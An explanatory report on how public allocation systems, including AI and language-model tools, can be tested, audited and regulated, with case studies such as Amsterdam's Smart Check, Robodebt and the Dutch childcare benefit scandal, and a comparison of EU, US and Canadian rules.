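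Language models are rarely tested on whole public budgets, according to *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper has four commercial models divide a hypothetical social budget among 12 areas of spending in Spain and Germany.

### Using a model to write the rule

A more modest use of a language model is to turn people's words into an explicit rule that ordinary software then applies. Unlike the St. Louis rankings, this approach lets people read the rule before it affects anyone, gives the same case the same answer every time, and lets a claimant who loses identify the part of the rule that led to the decision.

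Benefits law suits this approach well because it already contains numbers. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) translates a Californian food-aid decision into formal logic. San Diego County had proposed to end a man's benefits because he received $900 in unemployment insurance every two weeks, about $1,950 a month, which put him over the limit for a household of one. A program can check the household size, the income and the limit separately.

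Models can also propose new rules. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had models write rules for participatory budgeting, in which residents say which local projects a city should fund. On more than 600 real cases from four countries, the models' rules generally gave residents more of what they wanted than existing rules did, at a similar level of fairness. The researchers could show this before any city used the rules, but they still had to decide how to measure fairness.

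Vague wishes are harder to translate into code. Suppose the three farmers say, "Every household must have enough to drink, and we should share the rest fairly." With a floor of 10 units, the hay farmer gets 22 units if "fairly" means Nash welfare and 36 if it means maximin. A model that returned finished code for only one of these readings would settle the dispute for the farmers. The agency should ask the model for several readings and show the farmers the shares each would produce, because they can judge shares more easily than code.

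A language model's factual estimates need checking as well. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), a language model reads descriptions of local events and estimates each zone's water demand for the next hour, and an optimiser then runs the network. The model doesn't choose who deserves water, but if it regularly underestimates demand in a district whose events rarely appear in the descriptions, the optimiser will plan too little water for that district. Because the model makes new estimates every hour, staff need to keep comparing them with meter readings, whereas they can review a written rule once before using it.

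The main objection to explicit rules is that they handle unusual cases badly. Pokharel and colleagues describe earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households because those households would benefit more, a choice that could not have been based on a vulnerability score alone. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns humanitarian aid, proposes that a machine run a readable model while a person makes the judgments. It tested the method on an artificial population whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Such a test can show whether the method recovers known priorities, but real people may be less consistent. This division of labour also depends on staff having time for the exceptions. If they pass difficult cases back to a language model, no written rule will cover the claims of people with the most unusual needs.

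## What can be tested about a system's values

Suppose a water authority announces that its software guarantees every household enough water to drink. A sceptic could ask three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: did the people entitled to decide choose that guarantee, does the specification (the written or coded statement of what the system should do) express it, and does the running system behave as specified?

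Testing alone can settle only whether the system behaves as specified, because the specification defines the right result. The people who hold a value have to judge whether the specification expresses it, by comparing what they meant with the formula or with the allocations it produces. Testing can generate those allocations for them. The evidence on legitimacy is a record of who decided, whom they consulted, what objections they heard and who could still reverse the decision, and running the software cannot produce that record.

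The tanker experiment shows how a system can meet its specification without upholding the value behind it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that nobody should consider a plan that at some point leaves people without water for basic needs, however equal the distribution is on average. But their minimum requirement for equity allows such plans, so a tester who checked only that requirement could pass a policy the researchers would reject.

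### Reading the specification and the code

Reading a system's design documents and code is the easiest check, and reviewers can do it before the system affects anyone. For a learned system, they also need the trained model and its data. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model file and code of a system that scored welfare recipients in a European city for fraud risk. The scores drew on people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke.

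Rotterdam dropped its welfare fraud-scoring system in 2023. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have found the system's racial and gender biases before launch by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. They wrote after an investigation had shown whom the system disadvantaged, which made the suspicious categories easier to spot. Still, an official who sees language among the inputs to a fraud score can ask for a justification without running the system.

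A system can also be harmful even when its list of inputs looks harmless. The American health-care tool did not use race as an input, but it was biased because it predicted costs. A language model has no list of rules to read.

Sometimes much of a system's specification is secret or unwritten, so the agency using it has little to show an auditor. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people. The agency's own analysts choose the search terms and draw up the shortlists, but they kept no record of why they chose a term or left a candidate out.

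### Testing on constructed cases

A tester who can run the system can give it invented cases with known right answers, even without seeing inside it. The three farmers are a good test for an optimiser that maximises total benefit above a floor. With 66 units of water and a floor of 10 for each farm, it should return 46, 10 and 10. With a floor of 23, it should report that no solution exists. A program that lowers the floor without reporting it has failed, although its output would look normal.

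Another common method is to change one detail of a case and see whether the result changes. If two applicants differ only in nationality and get different scores, the system is using nationality. But a model with no nationality field will always give the two applicants the same score, even if it treats national groups differently through other inputs that vary with nationality.

Tests of language models need more variations, because irrelevant changes in wording can affect the models' answers. Han and colleagues repeated their fairness questions with siblings, competitors and refugees in place of pirates, and with disaster supplies in place of treasure. The general pattern of judgments stayed the same, which is good evidence that the pirate story had not produced it. But the models' judgments changed when they were shown other people's shares, and a test that always gave them the same information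 would have missed this.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a test of n independent cases finds no breach of a floor. If the system really breaks the floor in a fraction p of decisions, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 percent, the tester needs a clean run that would happen at most 5 percent of the time if p were 1 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

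n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester needs 299 cases without a breach. A test planned to allow for one breach needs 473 cases to support the same claim. Showing that breaches occur in under 0.1 percent of decisions requires 2,995 cases without a breach.

A dam with monthly releases supplies only 240 cases in twenty years. If the months were independent, 240 months without a breach would support a claim that the breach rate is under about 1.24 percent of months. But dry months come in clusters, and a low reservoir stays low for a while. If the months within each year are so closely correlated that a year amounts to one case, the tester has only 20 cases. Twenty years without a breach would then rule out, with the same confidence, only a breach rate above about 14 percent of years.

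The test cases have to come from simulation. A tester can generate 299 separate sequences of river flow, run the policy through each and examine one randomly chosen month from every run. Taking 299 consecutive months from one run would not work, because consecutive months are not independent. Even a correct sample only measures how the policy behaves in the simulator, so someone has to check the simulator too. Its average flows should match real ones, and its dry spells should last as long and come as often as real ones. It should also be able to reproduce a past drought that its builders did not use to tune it. This check is weakest for long droughts, the conditions that matter most, because twenty years of records contain few of them.

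The 1 percent figure is also an average. If droughts make up 5 percent of months, a policy that breaks the floor in 19 percent of drought months and in no other months has an overall breach rate of 0.95 percent, which meets the target. To test droughts to the same standard, a tester needs 299 drought cases without a breach, and whoever commissions the test has to ask for drought cases specifically.

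### Comparing outcomes across groups

Records of real decisions can reveal problems that nobody thought to construct a case for. This method needs each person's outcome and group, but not the code. Galdón-Clavell's team had about 497,000 records from Barcelona, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Their main measure was the disparate impact ratio:

selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group that does best

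American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, not proof. Outcomes for men and women over the whole process were statistically indistinguishable. On shortlists for jobs with mid-range salaries, however, the ratio for women was 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, based on only 285 records. Dividing the data into smaller groups shows more disparities, but some will appear by chance.

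An audit's conclusions can also depend on which year it examines. The agency's gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022.

Outcome comparisons cover only the people in the records. The Barcelona data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. A comparison of candidates' success rates would have missed their absence, which Galdón-Clavell found by comparing the pool with official labour statistics. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age, but missing documentation makes it hard to establish whether they did so here.

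About 24 percent of the records also lacked gender, which could hide a large gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 380 are men, 380 are women and 240 have no recorded gender. The agency shortlists 38 of the men, 38 of the women and none of the 240, so the recorded rate is 10 percent for both men and women. If all 240 were women, the true rate for women would be 6.1 percent, or 0.61 times the rate for men. This is the extreme case, but the records alone can't rule it out.

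The comparison also cannot show what caused a gap. The Barcelona data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so a low ratio might reflect the search, the analyst, or real differences between applicants for a particular job.

### Two fairness measures on the same counts

An auditor comparing groups also needs to know which measure of fairness applies. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit applications for investigation. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and serious errors are more common in group A.

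| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged, with an error | 48 | 16 |
| Flagged, without an error | 12 | 24 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants without an error | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The model finds 80 percent of the errors in each group. Applicants who made no error have a 30 percent chance of being investigated in either group, so the model is fair by this measure, called the *false positive rate*. But most flagged files from group A contain an error, while most from group B do not. The model is therefore unfair to group B by the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are wrong.

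To lower group B's false discovery rate to 20 percent while still finding 16 errors, the model could wrongly flag only 4 people. Group B's false positive rate would then be 5 percent, compared with 30 percent in group A. The conflict comes from the different numbers of errors in the two groups, so better programming won't remove it unless the model becomes nearly perfect.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate can both match across groups if the agency accepts that the model will find a smaller share of one group's errors. If the model flags 8 applications with errors and 2 without in group A, and 16 with errors and 4 without in group B, both groups have a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false discovery rate of 20 percent. But the model now finds 80 percent of group B's errors and only 13 percent of group A's. An auditor who has to pick the measure is making a policy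 decision that belongs to the agency or to whoever oversees it.

### Proving that a limit holds

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For a learned policy, it is often easiest to prove something about a small piece of fixed code that checks each decision. Suppose a policy proposes releasing a units from a reservoir with w units available, and the law requires a minimum flow of m. The fixed code releases

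r = the smaller of w and (the larger of a and m)

The larger of a and m is at least m. If w is also at least m, the smaller of that value and w is at least m, so the release meets the minimum. The proof works for any policy, so the auditor doesn't have to understand the learned part. The auditor still needs the fixed code and assurance that every release goes through it.

The proof doesn't cover months when w is less than m, because the code can't release water that isn't there. Covering those months requires assumptions about the river. If the minimum is 10 units a month and the inflow never drops below 4, each month of drought uses up at most 6 units of storage. A reservoir that starts a drought with 72 units can meet the minimum for 12 months if the code forbids any extra release that would leave less than 72. In the thirteenth month, only 4 units may be available. Officials can learn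 from this kind of proof exactly how bad a drought the guarantee covers, which they can't learn from a pass rate. The guarantee can still fail if the gauge misreads the water level or the drought is worse than assumed.

Training with a penalty, as in the tanker experiment, gives no such guarantee. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe stricter methods by other researchers. One adds a layer that corrects each action before the system carries it out. Another enforces hard limits during and after training, but it becomes less efficient as the required behaviour gets more complicated.

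### Questioning a system about its objective

Instead of watching what a system does, a tester can try to work out what it is trying to achieve. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest set of questions that would establish whether an agent shares a person's values, much like a driving test. They call the agent aligned if, in every situation s,

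V_best(s) − V_agent(s) ≤ ε

V_best is the most long-run reward anyone could get from that situation, measured by the person's own values. V_agent is what the agent's policy gets by the same measure, and ε is the shortfall the person will tolerate. ε is zero for exact alignment.

The test can be short because it doesn't have to discover the agent's exact weights. Suppose a water authority thinks one unit of household water is worth four units of irrigation. In its river basin, the only trades on offer are one household unit for 1, 3, 5 or 8 irrigation units. The authority would refuse 3 and accept 5, and so would any system whose own ratio lies between 3 and 5. Two questions therefore settle the matter:

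- If the system refuses 3 irrigation units for one household unit, its weights satisfy w_household > 3 × w_irrigation.
- If it accepts 5, they satisfy w_household < 5 × w_irrigation.

A system that gives both answers will agree with the authority about the other two trades. Two such questions were also enough in one of the paper's simulations, where an agent crosses an island and should stay out of the water.

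How much a tester can prove about a system's values depends on their access to the system. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is possible if the tester can read the agent's weights, query its rewards or its estimates of long-run value, or ask which of two whole courses of action it prefers. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only see individual actions, because the agent might act differently the next time it meets the same situation. For that case, they propose approximate methods that select informative situations to test. The best one was nearly always right in simulated grids, but it could still pass a misaligned agent.

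The proofs assume that the agent consistently pursues some objective, and that this objective is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows. An optimiser with a written formula fits these assumptions, but the language models that ranked homeless households in St. Louis fit them poorly because their rankings changed from one run to the next. The method also assumes that an agent's answers reflect how it will act. A test based on stated preferences would have passed the language models that picked an equal division from a list but hardly ever proposed one.

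The people who supply the values to test against are a further source of error. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first small trial with real people's preferences, the test classified 72 percent of agents correctly. An agency couldn't rely on a test that inaccurate to approve a system that distributes water or housing.

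Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built test environments are enough to verify an agent, within a chosen tolerance, across an unlimited number of other environments with the same situations and rewards. To use this result, the tester must be able to build any environment and read the agent's entire policy in it, which is far more access than an outside auditor usually has.

*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses this approach but checks its robot more simply, by measuring how far the robot's path departs from one a human demonstrated. A water agency could compare a policy's water releases with an experienced operator's in the same way. A close match would show that the policy acted like the operator in the months compared, but not that it would act as the operator would in a drought the operator never faced.

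### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of these checks on a single system. Smart Check screened welfare applications and flagged some for investigation, but it did not allocate benefits. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an official public description of the tool, staff checked each flag and made the final decision on the application. Even so, investigators can demand bank statements from people who are flagged and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime.

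Amsterdam began designing its welfare AI tool in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes a careful design process. The team chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code.

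In late 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, which the plan still did. It thought processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

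The team removed age and some other variables, which dealt with part of the first objection, and continued the project. The other two objections were about whether the city should be doing this at all, a question that could not be settled by a bias test. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

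The city did make an explicit choice of fairness measure. It wanted the people wrongly flagged in each group to make up the same share of all applicants in that group, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
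| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests bias against Dutch people. On the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The model's inputs did not include nationality, so a test that changed only an applicant's nationality would have found no bias.

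Unusually, the city checked its caseworkers too. They leaned the other way and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined, also grew.

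The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the reporters, it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, where the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large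 in either direction would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike.

The city gives a more favourable account of the results, in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts also differ on whether there was anything to compare the model with. According to the joint investigation, a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but according to Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods, the model had fully replaced the old screening. Without parallel decisions by caseworkers, nobody could tell whether the model or the mix of applicants had changed. The Algorithm Register entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still repeats the city's claim from before the pilot that it treats groups more equally and selects cases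 better than staff.

Outsiders can examine these claims only because of an arrangement that Lighthouse Reports, in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says it believes was the first of its kind. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. This protected the applicants, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether the model was unfair to migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that it might be, even after it was corrected for migrants as a whole.

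In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimates it spent around €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

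## Governments as verifiers

Governments have powers over allocation systems that other verifiers lack. A private auditor could have run most of Amsterdam's tests on Smart Check, but only the city could end the pilot. However, governments also own many of the systems they would check.

### Mandate, power and conflict of interest

The best argument for governments is that they can choose between values democratically. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) points out that a duty to reduce risk doesn't specify which values are at risk. Human rights can also conflict, and Mulligan and Bamberger want democratic processes to choose between them. Both are Berkeley professors, and one worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. If an auditor reports that a drinking-water floor reduces the three farmers' total benefit by 30 points, a legislature can decide whether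 the floor is worth that loss and put its decision into law.

Governments can also compel access. Auditors in Barcelona never learned how a vendor's platform ranked candidates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the European AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain its system. A company faces a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. These powers apply mainly to companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most other systems.

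The main objection to governments as verifiers is that an agency that bought software to save money has a reason to find that it works. Defenders reply that legislatures, audit offices and courts don't answer to the agency. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that by the time an official reviews a system's output, the designers have already fixed the objective and the trade-offs, and the official may approve each result without ever seeing those choices. He wants legislatures and regulators to set limits on what a system may optimise, and agencies to refuse contracts to vendors that can't show how they implement those limits. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary city, so his argument needs support from real cases.

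### Four systems that ended in court or an inquiry

Three of the four best-known failures involved fixed formulas and not AI in the usual sense.

| System | What the software did | In use | First known warning | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed arithmetic | 2015 to 2019 | Government lawyers, 2014 | A test case in the Federal Court |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Self-learning risk score | 2013 to about 2020 | Parents and their lawyer, from 2014 | Press, members of parliament and regulators |
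| Home care, Arkansas | Fixed sorting rules | 2016 to 2018 | People who lost care, 2016 | State courts |
| Home care, Idaho | Formula fitted to past spending | 2011 to 2016 | People who lost care, 2011 | A federal court |

The Robodebt software looked for welfare overpayments by dividing a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and comparing the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software flags A$500 of unreported income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and she has to find old payslips to prove she had none.

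The software did the arithmetic correctly, so it would have passed a test against its specification. The specification was unlawful, because entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that lawyers in the social services department had warned about this before the scheme began. In 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his decisions or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not use them.

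Outside oversight failed too. According to the Royal Commission, officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose 2017 report left the question of legality open. Ministers and officials then cited that report to defend the scheme. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government finally stopped relying on averages alone and conceded that the claimant's debt was invalid. By then, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the scheme had pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion.

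In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, a machine learning model scored applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an input, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. The damage after a check came largely from people and the law. Parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution often had to repay a whole year's benefit. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that about 35,000 families were wrongly accused in 2021, and they blame the self-learning system. But 2021 was when the government resigned over the scandal. Many families had already been in trouble for years, some after fraud investigations that had not started with the model.

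In March 2017, an in-house lawyer at the tax office advised that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act. That August, the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the treatment of the same group, about 230 families. Reporters at RTL Nieuws and Trouw and a few members of parliament kept asking for documents, and a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020. It blamed ministers, the tax office, the administrative courts, and parliament, which had passed the strict law. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court had upheld demands that parents repay whole years' benefits. The courts were independent of the tax office, but for years this didn't help the parents, because the judges read the law as strictly as the office did.

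In Arkansas, a nurse entered a disabled person's answers to a long questionnaire, and software sorted the person into one of a few dozen groups, each with a set number of hours of home care. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia lost 20 to 50 percent of their care in Arkansas and in Idaho, which had a similar scheme. The Verge reported in 2018 that the Arkansas lawsuits exposed mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which the agency had not found by itself.

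A state judge struck down the Arkansas rule in May 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The ruling ended the cuts but did not decide whether the formula was fair, and the state could have adopted the same formula again with proper notice. The Idaho ruling addressed the formula itself. Officials there had fitted a formula to past spending and used it to set each person's yearly care budget. They at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, obtained the formula and found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of the past records before fitting it. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula set budgets so arbitrarily that it violated the right to due process.

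The reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is therefore partly right. In every case, someone outside the agency eventually stopped the system because the law gave them the power to do so. But this took between two and seven years and usually depended on claimants finding a lawyer. These cases are also the failures that became famous. A system that an internal lawyer stopped in its first month would not have led to an inquiry, so the cases can't show how often internal checks work.

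### What audit offices found

An audit office can investigate without waiting for someone to sue. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the work of central government and reports to parliament, tested nine government algorithms against a list of basic requirements. Three met all of them. The other six had shortcomings, including weak control over the algorithm's performance, a risk of bias and poor protection against unauthorised access.

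Two years later the court examined many more systems in less depth. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments, and DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 120 were in regular use. The organisations had not weighed benefits against risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5 percent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public register of algorithms, which the government had introduced after the childcare scandal.

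The court also found that organisations have an incentive to understate risk, because European law puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. A presentation by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) quotes one organisation that had labelled its simpler systems as minimal risk and expected to relabel some "when we get round to the actual classification". Most of the 433 systems did not directly affect citizens or businesses, which makes the missing assessments less alarming. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that the two heaviest users were the police, with 23 systems, and the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, with 10.

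Organisations reported the 2024 figures themselves, so the figures could miss any system that an organisation didn't recognise as AI. In the 2022 audit, the court inspected the algorithms directly, but it covered only nine, which is too few to represent a whole government. The court couldn't shut down any system after either audit because it can only recommend changes.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2025) follows up its recommendations. Between 2014 and 2023 it published six reports on what ministries had done with its advice. In 2025 it instead put the findings in an internal database for use in budget letters and other work, which makes it harder for outsiders to see which advice a ministry ignored. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, describes growing awareness of algorithms and work to register them. But in a letter of August 2025,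 the cabinet acknowledged that too few systems were in the register and that this weakened oversight of high-risk uses, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

In March 2025 the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, reported that the government's website held only 33 records of algorithms. Someone also has to keep a register accurate, as Amsterdam's outdated claims about Smart Check showed.

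### Which allocation systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to have someone check such systems before they do harm. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and systems that set priorities for ambulances and emergency patients.

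This wording covers most of the tools that rank people. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples such as software that ranks applicants for social housing or divides limited hours of home care. It also counts tools that only flag applications for a human to investigate, because a flag can delay or end a payment, and that description fits Smart Check.

Tools that only prepare information can be exempt from the duties. The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant parts of the reports before deciding. The exemption depends on whether caseworkers do this review in practice. If a caseworker with 60 files reads only the summaries, someone could lose a benefit because of what a language model left out.

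Annex III covers water much more narrowly, mentioning only AI used as a *safety component* in its supply. Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software used only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

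The European Commission's draft guidelines give two examples of high-risk AI in water supply: a pressure sensor, and a system that predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. None of the draft's examples concerns dividing water among users. The closest to an allocation system is an electricity grid optimiser that forecasts demand, which the Commission says is not high-risk because separate systems handle safety. It also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to any harm is indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could disrupt the electricity supply. The Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and may be revised. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft's test for infrastructure a "narrow gateway", since a system must meet several conditions at once.

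An optimiser that divides river water among farms therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules. It counts as AI, since the Omnibus lists optimisation as an AI technique, but its purpose is distribution, not safety. The answer could change if a fault in the optimiser might leave a town without drinking water. A system that chose which households receive emergency water deliveries might also count as deciding on a public service. The rule on benefits is unlikely to help farm companies or irrigation districts, because the Commission reads it as protecting people, not businesses. So a municipality that ranks applicants for 100 flats will have to follow the high-risk rules, while a river authority that divides the water of a whole basin may not have to.

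### Who does the checking, and when

Providers check their own work for nearly all the systems listed in Annex III. According to Regulation 2026/1744, only the annex's biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. An agency that builds its own benefits software is the provider, so it certifies itself. A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is exempt. It has to document that conclusion and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

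Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment has to describe who will be affected, how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The public body sends the result to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, and a summary goes into a public database. The Omnibus lets public bodies reuse parts of their data-protection assessments and provides for a template questionnaire. This will save work, but it may also encourage officials to fill in a form without thinking much about the particular system.

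The act exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment. Even if a regulator decided that a water optimiser was a safety component, nobody would have to assess how it affected the rights of the people at the end of the canal. The checks would cover reliability and safety, but not whether the water was shared fairly.

The Omnibus makes it easier to test for discrimination. Agencies that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give anyone else access to it, so an outside auditor would probably have to send tests for the agency's staff to run, as the reporters did in Amsterdam. The new rule does not require agencies to test for bias.

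Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. This could add a verifier with no stake in the software, provided the commission knows the system exists and has staff who can understand the documents.

None of this has been tried on benefits software yet, because the Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if it doesn't. A housing score that a city introduces in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it. The Omnibus gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons for the delay. It is fair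 to delay rules that companies can't yet follow, but in the meantime claimants have to rely on older laws on discrimination, data protection and administrative decisions.

### The American and Canadian rules

The United States has no comparable statute for federal agencies' AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government programmes. The definition also includes effects on critical infrastructure and on access to critical government resources, so it could cover an optimiser that the Bureau of Reclamation relied on to divide a shortage on the Colorado River. The European list probably does not cover that use.

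Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that such systems met minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency has to stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver on the grounds that a practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer reports waivers to the budget office, and the agency publishes summaries of them and a yearly inventory of its AI. Someone who didn't help to build the system has to review the impact assessment, but the reviewer can work for the same agency.

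Before the memorandum, in December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it reviewed. The 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the state-run home-care tools in Arkansas and Idaho.

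Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. A department answers a long questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels. Experts must review systems at the second level and above, and a human must make the final decision at the third and fourth levels. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. The department publishes the questionnaire results before the system goes into use.

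| | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs off | Provider; public body for effects on rights | The agency's own officials | The department; ministers at the highest level |
| What the public sees | Database entry with a summary | Inventory and waiver summaries | Questionnaire results and a summary of the expert review |
| Covers fixed rules written by people | No | No | Yes |
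| Main duties apply from | December 2027 | April 2026 | April 2020 |

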